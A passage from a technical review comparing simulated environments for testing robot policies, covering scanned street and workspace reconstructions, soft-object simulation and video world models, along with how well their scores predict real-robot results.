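Video from one camera also doesn't reveal scale, such as whether a gap is 80 centimetres or a metre wide. *Wanderland* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by using a hand-held scanner that combines a laser, motion sensors and two cameras. The team scanned 530 indoor and outdoor scenes covering 3.8 million square metres. On the same scenes, the best methods that used images alone typically misplaced the camera by metres. Even after the team corrected the scale, the lowest typical error was 30 centimetres, enough to make a passable gap appear blocked.

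Liu and colleagues also gave three existing navigation models extra training, in their own laser-scanned scenes or in scenes built with the Vid2Sim method. Training in the laser-scanned scenes raised success by 5% to 14% in relative terms. With the Vid2Sim scenes, two models didn't improve and the third got 21% worse. All the test scenes were laser-scanned simulations too, so the result could partly reflect the similarity between training and test scenes. The scenes also contain no moving people.

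*SidewalkBench* combines laser-scanned streets with pedestrians who react to the robot's position. It has only 11 scanned scenes, each about 150 metres across, so most of its tests use generated scenes. When pedestrians crossed the robot's path at a crosswalk, the nine models tested succeeded in an average of 3.8% of trials. On long routes, the best model, OpenPilot, failed 0.68 times per 100 metres. At that rate, a 2-kilometre delivery would need about 14 human interventions.

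*WildCity* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2026) attempts reconstruction on a much larger scale. Its data cover 1,507 kilometres of driving in six US cities, recorded by cars with six cameras and a laser scanner. The average drive is nearly 84 kilometres long, and *WildCity* divides the drives into stretches of up to 5 kilometres. One such stretch takes about 60 million splats and two graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

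Image quality fell steadily as the stretches got longer. It also fell when the camera left the recorded route, which is unavoidable in a closed-loop test. A generative model can repair such views, but it sometimes adds things that weren't there. Better images also didn't always come with more accurate geometry. On a 2.5-kilometre stretch, the team's method had an average depth error of 6.6 metres. On a 250-metre stretch, the images matched the photographs much more closely, but the depth error was larger (the paper gives both 11.75 and 15.16 metres). Depth may still be accurate close to the car, but a developer would need to check that before relying on this geometry for collisions.

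Han and colleagues masked moving cars and people out of the images. As a proof of concept, a driving model chose where to go next and received an image from that position. They describe the motion as smooth but report no success rate and mention no collision test.

### Comparing the environments

| Environment | Appearance | Geometry | Motion | Moving people | Physical contact | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
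| *360CityArena* | 360-degree video | Ground plane only | Smooth on filmed paths | Real, but can't react | None | 750 by 650 metres |
| Ju and colleagues | Aerial photographs | Government mesh | Free | Animated, on set routes | Buildings, terrain and pedestrians | All of Hong Kong |
| Xie and colleagues | Splats from web video | Estimated from images; flat ground | Free within a scene | Animated, between random points | Walls, objects and pedestrians | 30 scenes from 15-second walks |
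| Liu and colleagues | Splats from scanner's cameras | Laser scan | Free within a scene | None | Scanned surfaces | 530 scenes, 3.8 km² |
| *SidewalkBench*, scanned scenes | Splats from scanner's cameras | Laser scan | Free within a scene | Animated; can respond to the robot | Scanned surfaces and pedestrians | 11 scenes, about 0.25 km² |
| Han and colleagues | Splats from car cameras | Depth errors of several metres | Free, but views degrade off the route | Removed | None described | 1,507 km of driving |

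The filmed streets are the best test of whether the delivery robot can pick out a shop in a crowded district. Only the Hong Kong environment can test a long walking route with footbridges and dead ends. A laser-scanned street is the safest choice for testing steering around obstacles, because the widths of the gaps are accurate.

### Which environments met a real robot

Xie and colleagues provide the clearest physical evidence. They trained policies in their scenes and ran them, without further training, on a four-wheeled delivery robot in real places absent from the training scenes. The robot had to come within half a metre of a goal 5 to 15 metres away.

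| Training | Empty path | Static obstacles | People walking towards the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 scenes, camera sees a coloured mesh | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 1 scene, camera sees splats | 0 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 5 scenes, camera sees splats | 12 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 30 scenes, camera sees splats | 17 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 11 of 20 |

The coloured mesh came from the same reconstructions, so the contrast is good evidence that the more realistic images helped. It doesn't show that the method beats a well-made conventional simulator, because a policy that can't follow an empty path is a weak baseline. With 20 trials, the 95% confidence interval for the last result is about 34% to 74%.

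*SidewalkBench* includes a smaller check of simulation against reality. After training on simulated examples, one model's success at crossings with pedestrians rose from 13.6% to 69% in simulation and from 0% to 40% in reality. Its success at obeying a pedestrian's stop gesture rose from 0% to 49% in simulation and from 0% to 50% in reality. The simulator matched the direction of both real changes, but this was to be expected, since training on a task should improve a model that almost always fails at it. The team says that broad conclusions about transfer need more validation. *UrbanVerse* uses city videos to build similar streets instead of exact copies, so its real trials, which included a Coco delivery robot, don't test the accuracy of a copy either.

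The other claims of realism rest on the source of the data or on comparisons with measurements. The Akihabara footage is real, but the human scores come from people using the virtual world, not walking the streets. Ju and colleagues state that they did no real-world deployment. Han and colleagues compared their reconstructions with photographs and laser readings, which tests fidelity but not whether results in the reconstructions predict real-world results. *SidewalkBench* also reports that models' scores in generated and scanned scenes were strongly correlated, and infers that generated scenes are useful for predicting real performance. Both sets of scores come from simulation, so the inference holds only if scores in the scanned scenes predict performance on real streets.

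A more direct test would run several policies in both a real place and its simulated copy. Xie and colleagues published side-by-side pictures of at least one such pair, but no matching scores.

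## Building rooms and robot workspaces from scans

Navigation researchers had realistic copies of buildings, including those in Matterport3D, Gibson and Habitat, well before Gaussian splatting existed. Jain and colleagues note that Gibson and Habitat relied on specialised and expensive scanning equipment. An agent can look around such a building, walk through it and bump into the walls. But a scan usually records a room as one continuous surface, so a cup on a table or a drawer in a cabinet is part of that surface and can't move separately.

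This is good enough for a robot that only has to drive to a point, such as the LoCoBot. A robot arm has to pick the cup up, so its simulator needs the cup as a separate object with its own shape, weight and friction. The cup and the room also have to look real, because most recent policies for robot arms choose their actions from camera images.

### Real backgrounds behind simulated objects

SIMPLER, the set of simulated workspaces from Li and colleagues, gets a realistic room without scanning it. The team took the first frame of a video of the real robot at work and erased the robot and the objects with an image-editing tool. The simulator draws only the arm and the objects, and the program pastes them over the photograph, much as film-makers do with a green screen:

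I′ = M × I_sim + (1 − M) × I_real

M is 1 for pixels that show the simulated arm or objects and 0 for all others. The team also copied colours and textures from photographs onto the simulated objects and arm.

Matching only part of the image didn't help. When Li and colleagues tested three policies on opening and closing drawers, the Mean Maximum Rank Violation (MMRV) was 0.087 with no matching. It rose to 0.142 when they used the real background and drawer textures but left the arm's colours unchanged, and fell to 0.050 when they matched all three. They suspect that inconsistencies within an image disrupt the policies.

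The simulated arm must also respond to commands as the real one does. The team replayed recorded commands in simulation and adjusted the joints' stiffness and damping until the simulated gripper followed the recorded path. On a task of picking up a drinks can, MMRV was 0.031 with the fitted values, and 0.070 and 0.100 with two less accurate settings.

For six policies on a Google robot, the correlation between simulated and real success averaged 0.924 across three groups of tasks. Comparing a policy's predicted actions with recorded ones, without running the policy, gave a correlation of only 0.308. However, three of the six policies were the same network at different stages of training, and such versions are usually easy to tell apart.

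SIMPLER also correctly predicted which of two policies would be more affected by a change in the real arm's appearance. In simulation, Octo-Base never succeeded with the arm's original colours but succeeded 29.3% of the time with one of the adjusted versions, while RT-1-X was less sensitive to the arm's appearance. When the team then wrapped the real arm in gift paper, Octo-Base's performance fell more than RT-1-X's.

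The method fails for a camera on the robot's wrist. As the wrist moves towards a cup, nearby objects should grow faster in the image than distant ones, and parts of the table that the cup was hiding should come into view. A single photograph doesn't contain the depth or the hidden surfaces needed to render these changes. Most recent VLAs use a wrist camera, so SIMPLER can't supply one of their inputs. Simulated objects also don't cast proper shadows on the photographed table. For five newer VLAs, *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* reports an average correlation of only 0.402 between SIMPLER and real-world results.

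### From a short video to a working copy

PolaRiS rebuilds the whole workspace in 3D, so it can draw the view from any camera position, including the wrist. Jain and colleagues released a preprint in December 2025 and published a revised version at the conference Robotics: Science and Systems (RSS) in 2026. The construction has seven steps:

1. **Filming.** Someone films the workspace for two to five minutes with an ordinary camera, and makes a separate video of the robot. A printed board with a pattern of known size lies in the scene. Filming usually takes 5 to 10 minutes in all.
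2. **Camera positions.** A program called COLMAP finds the same points in many frames and calculates where the camera was each time. The board supplies the scale in metres and the orientation of the scene.
3. **Appearance.** Gaussian splatting turns the frames into a scene that the computer can draw from new viewpoints.
4. **Collision shape.** The program calculates depth from many viewpoints, merges the results and extracts a mesh. The simulator Isaac Sim uses this mesh for collisions, while the camera images come from the splats.
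5. **Robot.** The program assigns each splat in the robot's scan to the arm segment it depicts, so that the splats move with the joints. A laboratory needs to do this only once for each robot.
6. **Objects.** The user photographs each object from several sides. TRELLIS, a generative model, turns the photographs into a complete textured mesh and fills in any surfaces that the photographs don't show.
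7. **Assembly.** The user places the robot and objects in the scene and defines success. With the team's graphical editor, assembly typically takes less than 5 minutes, according to the preprint by Jain and colleagues.

A new workspace typically needs less than 20 minutes of human effort and is ready within an hour. Most of the wait is for reconstruction, which takes up to about 30 minutes on one consumer graphics card, according to the preprint.

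PolaRiS uses a variant of Gaussian splatting in which the coloured blobs are flat discs, because discs can lie along a surface and so produce a more accurate mesh. Each disc has a centre, an orientation, a size, a colour and an opacity. To colour a pixel, the computer finds the discs along that line of sight and blends them from front to back:

C = Σ_i c_i α_i Π_{j<i} (1 − α_j)

Here c_i is the colour of disc i, and α_i is its opacity at that point. The product is the share of light that gets through the discs in front. If a half-transparent red disc lies in front of a solid white one, the pixel is an equal mix of red and white.

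The discs start as a rough guess. The program draws the scene from each recorded camera position, compares the result with the real frame, and adjusts the discs to reduce the squared difference in colour. Two extra penalties push the discs towards forming thin, smooth surfaces. The program fits the discs only to the filmed viewpoints, so a workspace for a wrist camera also needs footage from close to the table, where that camera will go.

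The robot's splats need one more calculation. If the joint angles are q, and segment ℓ of the arm has rotation R_ℓ(q) and position t_ℓ(q), then a splat with centre μ and shape Σ becomes

μ′ = R_ℓ(q) μ + t_ℓ(q) and Σ′ = R_ℓ(q) Σ R_ℓ(q)ᵀ

The splats therefore follow the simulated arm exactly, and the policy sees a photorealistic arm in the right pose.

The scanned room stays rigid, so a drawer in it won't open unless someone models the drawer separately. PolaRiS also records how objects look but not what they weigh. Unless the user enters a mass, the simulator calculates one from a default density. *Measuring Asset and Scene Reconstruction Effects in Real-to-Sim Robot Evaluation* (Verma, Cilio and colleagues, 2026) gives this default as 1,000 kilograms per cubic metre, the density of water. An empty 330-millilitre drinks can modelled as a solid would therefore weigh about 330 grams, more than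 twenty times its real weight. Li and colleagues avoided this error in SIMPLER by looking up the mass of an empty can.

### Five policies in six workspaces

Jain and colleagues tested PolaRiS with six real workspaces and a simulated copy of each. The robot was a Franka arm with one camera on its wrist and another beside it. Tasks included stacking blocks and putting scissors into a container. Five VLAs each made 20 attempts per workspace on the real robot (600 in total) and 50 per workspace in simulation.

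Scores gave partial credit for reaching an object, lifting it and placing it. A policy that always lifted the scissors and then dropped them would score two thirds without completing the task. The correlations therefore describe progress through a task and could differ if only completed tasks counted.

The average correlation was 0.83 in the RSS version and 0.9 in the preprint, whose main text lists only four policies. Both versions give 0.81 for the worst workspace. The 0.83 and 0.81 may not be comparable, which could explain why the average is so close to the minimum. According to the RSS version, the 0.81 was calculated without bootstrapping (repeatedly resampling the rollouts to estimate uncertainty). Resampling adds noise, which tends to lower a correlation.

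With only five policies, the correlation in any one workspace is uncertain. For a correlation of 0.81, Fisher's method gives a 95% interval from −0.25 to 0.99. High correlations in all six workspaces are much stronger evidence than a high correlation in one, but the six tests aren't independent because they use the same five policies. The policies are also closely related, since all five come from Physical Intelligence or its researchers and one is an early version of another. The results are good evidence that PolaRiS can separate strong from weak policies in this family, but they don't show how well it would rank two similarly good policies or a policy of a different design.

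Scores from hand-built scenes were much less useful for predicting real performance. The team also tested the policies on LIBERO, a popular simulated benchmark, after training them on its tasks for 50,000 steps. Nearly all scored between 90% and 95%, although their real performance ranged from poor to good. The LoCoBot agents had shown the same problem in Habitat.

PolaRiS scores also had a correlation of 0.98 with scores from RoboArena, a benchmark in which several institutions test policies on real robots, but the comparison included only four policies. RoboArena includes soft objects and complicated contacts that PolaRiS doesn't cover.

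The simulated scores are less reliable as estimates of real performance, and Jain and colleagues see much room to improve them. Relative to its real performance, the policy PaliGemma-binning did worse in simulation than the other policies did.

Other workspaces built from splats have given similar results. In *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026), simulated and real rankings agreed in 8 of 9 combinations of scene and task. The project also tries to use measures of scan quality to predict whether the simulated rankings will be reliable, which would help developers who can't run real trials in every new room.

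### Images or physics

The original policies did not perform reliably in PolaRiS. To find out whether the images or the movements caused this, Jain and colleagues connected the real robot to the simulator in two ways. Performance didn't drop when the policy saw real images and the real arm copied the simulated arm's movements. It fell by about 25% when the policy saw simulated images and the simulated arm copied the real arm's movements. They conclude that differences in appearance are the main source of error.

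This experiment tested only one policy, π0-FAST, on three tasks. The result is good evidence that the simulated arm moves accurately. However, the set-up with simulated images also used simulated objects in place of real ones, so some of the 25% drop could come from simulated objects sliding or tipping differently.

In another experiment, the team varied the realism of the images and adapted the policies to each type. Splats gave the highest correlation, but conventional graphics and even scenes without textures gave reasonable ones. The team also varied friction and mass by up to 20% and the arm's control settings by up to 10%. All the policies did worse, but the correlation stayed at 0.76 or above. Rankings can evidently stay reliable despite moderate errors in physics, but the default density can cause much larger errors, as in the example of the drinks can.

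Verma and colleagues tested the effect of more careful modelling by building two simulated copies of one real workspace with a two-armed robot. The default copy followed a recipe based on PolaRiS, with object sizes judged by eye and default physics. For the calibrated copy, they measured sizes with a printed board, had a vision-language model estimate each object's mass, and took friction from a table of materials. They also gave hollow objects more accurate collision shapes. In the default copy, the simulator approximated each object with convex pieces, which filled in the insides of bowls and mugs.

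Two VLAs, π0.5 and MolmoAct2, attempted five tasks 20 times each in both copies and on the real robot. These are some of the average scores:

| Task and policy | Maximum | Real robot | Calibrated copy | Default copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack bowls, MolmoAct2 | 50 | 29.75 | 25.75 | 16.75 |
| Move a cup, π0.5 | 10 | 3.65 | 3.75 | 0.25 |
| Put bottles in a bin, MolmoAct2 | 20 | 9.50 | 5.95 | 6.25 |
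| Stack blocks, MolmoAct2 | 30 | 3.50 | 7.75 | 12.75 |

Across all ten combinations of task and policy, the average error was 7.0 percentage points in the calibrated copy and 17.5 in the default copy. The 95% interval for the improvement is 5 to 17 points, so careful modelling clearly brought the scores closer to the real results. The correlation was 0.90 in the calibrated copy and 0.51 in the default copy, but the interval for that difference includes zero.

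Better scores did not improve the choice between the two policies. The real trials showed a clear difference between the policies on only two of the five tasks. In both copies, the policies ranked in the correct order on one of these tasks but in the reverse order on the other, block stacking, where MolmoAct2 scored zero in 13 of 20 real attempts but never in simulation. Because both copies had this error, the cause is probably something they shared, such as the simulated arm.

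The study can't show which improvement mattered, because sizes, shapes, physics and the scan of the room all changed together. Verma and colleagues work for Kaedim, whose software produced the calibrated copy, and they built the default copy themselves. They used one photograph per object where PolaRiS uses several, and they don't report adapting the policies to the simulator. An outside company, Robocurve, ran and scored the real trials, although Kaedim paid for them. The results give good reason to measure and weigh objects, but they are weak evidence about PolaRiS as a whole.

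### Whether to adapt a policy before testing it

Jain and colleagues addressed the visual differences with co-training, which means training one policy on a mixture of simulated and real data. They steered the simulated robot through about 350 demonstrations in 15 scenes that shared no objects with the test scenes. They then trained each policy for another 1,000 steps on 10% simulated and 90% real data, which typically took less than 25 minutes.

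Without co-training, the correlation was too low to rank the policies accurately. Co-training on demonstrations from other scenes worked about as well as co-training on a mixture that included the test tasks, so the extra training seems to help policies cope with simulated images in general. Correlation improved after a few hundred steps and was consistently high at 1,000, but got worse when training went on too long.

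The policy tested in simulation is now an altered version of the one the developer wants to evaluate. Jain and colleagues treat the alteration as part of the measurement. They give every policy the same extra training, then compare the altered version's score in simulation with the original's score in the real world. The two versions don't have to be identical if the simulated scores predict the real ones.

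This defence holds only if policies respond similarly to the extra training. PaliGemma-binning still did badly in simulation afterwards, perhaps because it had not learned from other robot data before its main training. A new policy might adapt unusually well or badly, which would make its simulated score misleading. The test can't rule this out because it covered only five related policies.

Adaptation could also remove the weakness that a test should reveal. For example, a policy that fails whenever the lighting is unfamiliar might become more tolerant after training on simulated images, which have slightly wrong light and missing shadows. The adapted version would then pass a simulated test under a new lamp, even though the original would still fail under that lamp in a real kitchen.

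*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* reports that in REALM, a different simulator, a little extra training raised the average Spearman correlation with real rankings from 0.700 to 0.875. But too much training fitted the policies to fixed movements and hid how badly they performed when conditions changed. The demonstrations came from the tasks under test, so the policies could learn the tasks as well as the look of the simulator. Taking demonstrations from other scenes and tasks, as in PolaRiS, reduces this risk.

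A developer can check for the problem by running the original and adapted versions of a few policies on the real robot. If both versions score about the same, the extra training probably hasn't changed the abilities that matter. Jain and colleagues ran only the originals on the real robot, so they didn't make this check. Co-training also requires access to a policy's weights and, ideally, its original training data, and a company that rents a policy through an online service may have neither.

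### Soft objects

Another way to narrow the visual gap is to adjust the simulator instead of the policy. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* extends this approach to objects that bend. Its policies, trained only on real data, had to pack a plush sloth into a small box, thread a rope into a clip and push a rigid T-shaped block to a target.

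The team scanned the workspace and objects with a phone, whose colours differ from those of the robot's cameras. To correct this, they compared five real images with matching simulated ones and fitted a quadratic formula for each colour channel:

f(p) = f_0 + f_1 p + f_2 p²

Here p is the brightness of the channel in the simulated image, and f(p) is the corrected value.

The sloth and the rope also needed a new physics model, which represents each as a cloud of small masses with springs between those that are close together. To set the stiffness of the springs, the team filmed a person handling the object in front of three depth cameras. A program then adjusted each spring until the simulated object moved like the one in the video. In simulation, only friction holds the sloth in the robot's grip, so it can slip.

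The team compared four types of policy, most of them at several stages of training. They also tested the simulator without the colour correction or without the fitted physics, and compared it with the general-purpose simulator IsaacLab. The table gives the correlation between simulated and real success:

| Simulator | Plush toy | Rope | T-shaped block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | 0.944 | 0.901 | 0.915 |
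| No colour correction | 0.805 | 0.714 | 0.529 |
| No fitted physics | 0.694 | 0.832 | 0.905 |
| IsaacLab | Not possible | 0.237 | 0.649 |

Colour mattered most for the rope and the block, but physics mattered most for the plush toy. PolaRiS's finding that appearance causes most of the error may therefore not hold for soft objects. IsaacLab had to represent the rope as a chain of rigid links, and it couldn't simulate grasping the toy stably enough to run the task.

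The policies had an easier test than those in PolaRiS. Each had learned its task from 39 to 60 demonstrations in the same workspace, and the team had varied the brightness and colour of the training images. This may explain why the policies needed no adaptation. The study doesn't show that colour correction would be enough for a general-purpose VLA in an unfamiliar room. Including partly trained versions of the policies also makes high correlations easier to achieve, as in SIMPLER.

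A further experiment tested the simulator's physics alone. The team replayed the real robot's commands in simulation from the same starting positions, so the policy didn't choose the actions and the images couldn't affect the result. The simulated and real outcomes (success or failure) matched in 238 of 300 attempts with the toy (79%), 353 of 405 with the rope (87%) and 174 of 192 with the block (91%).

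The simulation tended to overstate success with the toy and understate it with the block. With the toy, 37 of the 169 trials that failed in reality succeeded in simulation, perhaps because the simulated contact or friction was too simple. With the block, 17 of the 80 real successes failed in simulation, while only one real failure succeeded. A developer would therefore need real trials of each task to find out whether simulation overstates or understates success on it.

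## Using a video model as the environment

Scanned workspaces such as PolaRiS depend on a physics engine, so someone has to supply the shape, mass and friction of every object. A world model doesn't need these properties because it has learned from recordings what usually happens when a robot moves. It can start a new scene from one photograph per camera, but it has no built-in rule that objects persist, so a cup may vanish during a simulation.

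### The loop between policy and video

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Ctrl-World*, describe the loop for a robot arm. In slightly simplified form, it is

A_t ~ π(o_t, l) and o_{t+1}, …, o_{t+H} ~ W(h_t, o_t, A_t)

Here o_t is the current set of camera images with the arm's pose, l is the instruction, and A_t is the policy's next H actions. The world model W takes these actions, the current images and a few earlier images, h_t, and generates the next H sets of images. The policy receives the last set and chooses its next actions. In Ctrl-World, H is 15, which covers one second, so a 20-second attempt takes 20 rounds. A person then watches the video and decides whether the robot succeeded. *WorldGym* describes an earlier system in which a vision-language model does this scoring.

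Guo and colleagues further trained a general video generator on DROID, an open collection of 95,599 recordings of one type of robot arm in 564 scenes. This took two to three days on 16 H100 graphics processors. The model also worked in the team's own laboratory, with cameras in new positions, without further training.

A video model's errors differ from those of a physics engine. When a model generates only one outside camera view, an object can jump into the gripper without any contact, which turns a miss into a success. Generating the wrist camera's view as well made such errors much rarer. Other errors make a good grasp look like a failure, such as when a cup dissolves as the gripper touches it. A tester therefore can't assume that a world model will overestimate success or that it will underestimate it.

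Errors also build up, because each generated image becomes part of the input for the next. To limit this, Ctrl-World keeps seven earlier frames, one to two seconds apart, and labels each with the arm's pose. When the arm returns to a pose, the network can use the earlier frame from that pose. Without this memory, the predictions became blurry.

### Two tests of Ctrl-World

Guo and colleagues ran three policies from the π0 family in the world model and on a real arm, from the same starting images. The tasks included folding towels, opening drawers and closing a laptop. Each policy went for the right object about as often in the video as on the real arm, but policies completed the task less often in the video. The world model generated collisions, rotations and sliding objects inaccurately, and its video sometimes left out the repeated attempts that policies make on the real arm after a missed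 grasp.

Jain and colleagues were more critical, concluding that open video models were not yet reliable enough to test policies in varied scenes. In December 2025, they reported running four policies in Ctrl-World as a comparison for PolaRiS, with people scoring the videos. The Mean Maximum Rank Violation (MMRV) was 0.22, which means Ctrl-World misranked some policies whose real-world performance differed substantially. The version published in 2026 added a fifth policy, and the MMRV was 0.23. Jain and colleagues blamed "heavy hallucinations" when the robot handled objects.

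The two results are compatible. Choosing the right object happens before contact, where Ctrl-World is fairly accurate, but Jain and colleagues also gave points for lifting and placing, which require contact.

Ctrl-World was more useful as a source of training examples. For each of several tasks with unfamiliar objects or instructions, Guo and colleagues used it to generate 400 attempts, and people picked 25 to 50 successful ones. Further training on these raised the π0.5 policy's success rate from 38.7% to 83.4%. Human selection removed many of the video model's errors, which would have affected a test score. The team doesn't expect the method to improve low-level skills such as grasping, because the video model isn't accurate enough.

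### RoboWorld and the training mismatch

*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) addresses the build-up of errors by changing how the model trains. A video model normally trains on real past frames, but in use it has to continue from its own imperfect ones. One remedy is to generate whole videos during training and learn from those, but this is slow and can teach the model the wrong effects of actions. Suppose a cup has drifted left in the generated video, while the recording shows the gripper closing on the cup in its original place. Training on this pair would teach the model to move the cup to the gripper.

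The new method, Step Forcing, exposes the model to a small dose of its own errors. Like most video generators, the model turns random noise into an image in steps. During training, the program mixes a real frame x with noise ε:

x_t = tε + (1 − t)x

The value of t runs from 0 (a clean frame) to 1 (pure noise). The model estimates the direction v from the clean frame to the noise, and the program takes one step back towards the clean frame:

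x̂ = x_t − Δt × v

x̂ contains the model's typical mistakes, whereas a perfect estimate would give the same real frame with less noise. The model then learns to predict clean frames from a history of these imperfect ones. In a random share of cases, the program skips this step and uses the real noisy frame instead. These "anchor" frames keep the actions matched to their true results.

Both parts helped. The team measured quality by the Fréchet Video Distance (FVD), which is lower when generated videos are more like real ones. For the wrist camera, FVD was 231 with the full method, 258.5 without the self-made step and 294 without the anchors. The training also takes little compute. In a small experiment, each update needed two passes through the network, compared with about 344 for a method that generates whole videos.

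The finished model needs only four steps per image and reuses earlier calculations, so it produces 15.3 frames per second, roughly the speed of the original recordings. Ctrl-World produces 5.7 frames per second with the same number of steps.

For the main test, Jeon and colleagues took starting images from the real-robot benchmark RoboArena and ran eight policies in the world model. The 4,186 attempts, each 30 seconds long, took about 100 hours of H100 time, or 86 seconds per attempt. The results had a Pearson correlation of 0.989 with the RoboArena leaderboard. The Spearman correlation was 0.970, about what swapping two neighbouring policies in the ranking would produce. Fisher's method gives a 95% interval of 0.94 to 1.00 for the Pearson correlation, so the agreement is clearly strong even with only eight policies.

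It is less clear why RoboWorld did so much better than Ctrl-World. Jeon and colleagues compared the two models' image quality but didn't use Ctrl-World to rank the eight policies. The improvement could come from the new training, the scoring method, policies that were easier to tell apart, or the large number of attempts, about 520 per policy. The correlation did rise as they added attempts. RoboWorld was trained on DROID, which was recorded with the same type of robot that RoboArena uses, so a developer with a different robot would need recordings of that robot and a new validation.

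The team also used an image editor to move the starting scenes into mines, spacecraft and disaster sites. The correlation with the leaderboard was still 0.970, so the new backgrounds barely changed the ranking. But the leaderboard comes from ordinary rooms, and nobody ran the policies in a real mine. The correlation would also be high if the video model failed to simulate whatever makes a mine difficult.

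### What the automatic judge may hide

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored the attempts from 0 to 5. The scale is meant to separate the policy's failures from the world model's. If the video breaks down as the robot touches the object, the policy gets 3 points. If it breaks down while the robot is handling the object, the policy gets 4, the same as for a near miss. This is fairer than recording a failure, but it gives a policy most of the points for a grasp that nobody could observe. When many videos break down at contact, the ranking depends largely on which policies reach the right object.

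| Scoring method | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 0 to 5 | 0.989 | 0.970 |
| GPT-4o, 0 to 5, also judging success from the wrist camera | Not reported | 0.862 |
| GPT-4o, success or failure only | 0.901 | 0.922 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0 to 5 | 0.944 | Not reported |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, success or failure only | 0.876 | Not reported |

The correlation remains high with every method, so the main result doesn't depend on one judge. But the highest figures come from one combination of judge and scale, and the team compared the methods on the same eight policies. If this comparison guided the choice of method, 0.989 is slightly too high.

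GPT-4o's scores were also too high. They averaged about one point above people's scores on about 100 attempts, and GPT-4o sometimes reported success when nothing in the scene had changed. If it overrated every policy equally, the scores would be wrong but the ranking would stay the same. GPT-4o also receives only one frame per second, so it can miss a brief slip. The program scores each half of the video separately and keeps the higher score, so a robot that places a cup correctly and then knocks it over can still get a 5. A developer can check for these problems by having people score a random sample of each policy's videos without knowing which policy produced them.

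### Testing Gemini Robotics policies in Veo

In Google DeepMind's study, people scored the videos instead. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) adapted the company's video generator, Veo 2, to a two-armed robot with four cameras. The team tested eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on five tasks, such as putting a snack bar into a lunch bag. The tests used 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and some instructions contained typing errors or were in another language. Each attempt lasted eight seconds and counted as a success or a failure. The whole study included more than 1,600 trials on real robots.

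In familiar scenes, the simulator ranked the eight versions accurately but underestimated their success rates. To test unfamiliar scenes, the team used an image editor to change the overhead camera's view, for example by adding a soft toy. A second version of Veo then generated matching views for the other three cameras. The team rebuilt the edited scenes with real objects to check the predictions.

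The simulator predicted that extra objects would harm the best policy least, a coloured cloth on the table more, and an unfamiliar target object most. These predictions closely matched the real trials, with an MMRV of 0.06 and a Pearson correlation of 0.86. The correlation is calculated across four types of change, not across policies. With so few points, Fisher's method gives a 95% interval of about −0.58 to 1.00, so the correlation adds little to the ranking. The videos also helped diagnose failures, such as the policy reaching for a familiar banana when the instruction named an unfamiliar brush.

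The simulator also allowed tests too dangerous to stage, such as asking a robot to pick up something next to a person's hand. A language model proposed scenes and instructions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept only those in which the scene contained a hazard, the safe action depended on both the image and the instruction, and something was ambiguous, such as which of two bottles to pick up. The team also left out obviously dangerous instructions, such as pouring bleach on electronics, because a filter can reject those without a simulation.

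In one video, the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" and the gripper touched a human hand beside the block. In another, the robot closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. Both behaviours also occurred when the team repeated the scenes with real props.

These cases show that the method can find real dangers, but the study doesn't report how many of the predicted dangers were false alarms or how many real ones the simulator missed. As the *MANIGUARD* results showed, a simulator can reproduce unsafe behaviour without predicting how often it happens. Developers should therefore use such videos to decide what to test with props, and shouldn't treat a video without accidents as evidence of safety.

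The team also reports that contact with small objects remains difficult. In one video, a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another.

### Street View in Project Genie

A video model can also generate a street for a delivery robot. *Simulate real-world places with Project Genie and Street View* (Rivas, Herbert and Segaran, 2026) announced such a feature for Google's Genie on 19 May. The user picks a place in the United States, describes a character and can choose a style such as "Stone Age". Genie then generates a world for them to explore.

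Street View supplies only the starting location. Genie generates everything beyond it, and the announcement includes no guarantee that the next street will match the real one. A robot policy could take the correct turn toward a real café and not find it because Genie generated a different street. The feature can therefore supply varied streets for practice, but it can't test whether a robot would find a particular shop.

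Google says Genie "can provide a virtual environment for AI agents or robots". Google's agent SIMA 2 already trains in Genie, and the driving company Waymo uses it to simulate roads. But Google calls Project Genie an experimental prototype, and its announcement includes no measurement of geographic accuracy. The Decoder's *Google pairs its Genie world model with Street View* describes soft textures, unstable geometry and surreal transitions in early examples.

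### Real images along the whole route

*CityRAG* (Chou, Herrmann et al., 2026) ties the entire route to real images. Its model receives a first image, a camera path and Street View frames from along that path. The team trained it on pairs of recordings of the same street made at different times, and the model had to reproduce one recording from its first image and the frames of the other. Buildings and roads are the same in both recordings, so the model learned to copy them from the Street View frames, but weather and traffic differ, so it had to take them from the first image.

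On 100 test routes in ten cities, the average position error was 2.49% of the path length, compared with 7.78% for the best alternative. The camera's direction was off by 6.3 degrees, compared with 57.9. Two of the cities, London and São Paulo, were not in the training data, and image quality there was about the same. None of the alternatives was designed for this task, so they are weak baselines.

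The 2.49% figure shows how well the camera followed the requested path, not whether the buildings are in the right places. Before calculating it, the team shifted, rotated and rescaled each generated path to fit the real one, so the figure would not reveal a street that is 20% too short throughout.

A second measure compares the appearance of roads, buildings and signs at matching points. CityRAG scored 0.611 and the best alternative scored 0.370, where 1 is a perfect match. However, the measure only includes points that show a fixed structure in both videos, so a building that the model replaced with sky would not be counted. Neither measure shows whether a café's door is in the right place.

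CityRAG also isn't ready to be a robot's environment. Generating a 73-frame clip takes 30.5 seconds on eight Nvidia B200 processors. Chou and colleagues didn't test any robot policies, and their training images include no rain, snow or night scenes. They had Google's permission to use 5.5 million panoramas, and an outside developer can't count on getting the same permission.

### Four checks before trusting a world model

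A developer can find many of these problems without a new real trial by using recordings of the robot that were not in the model's training data.

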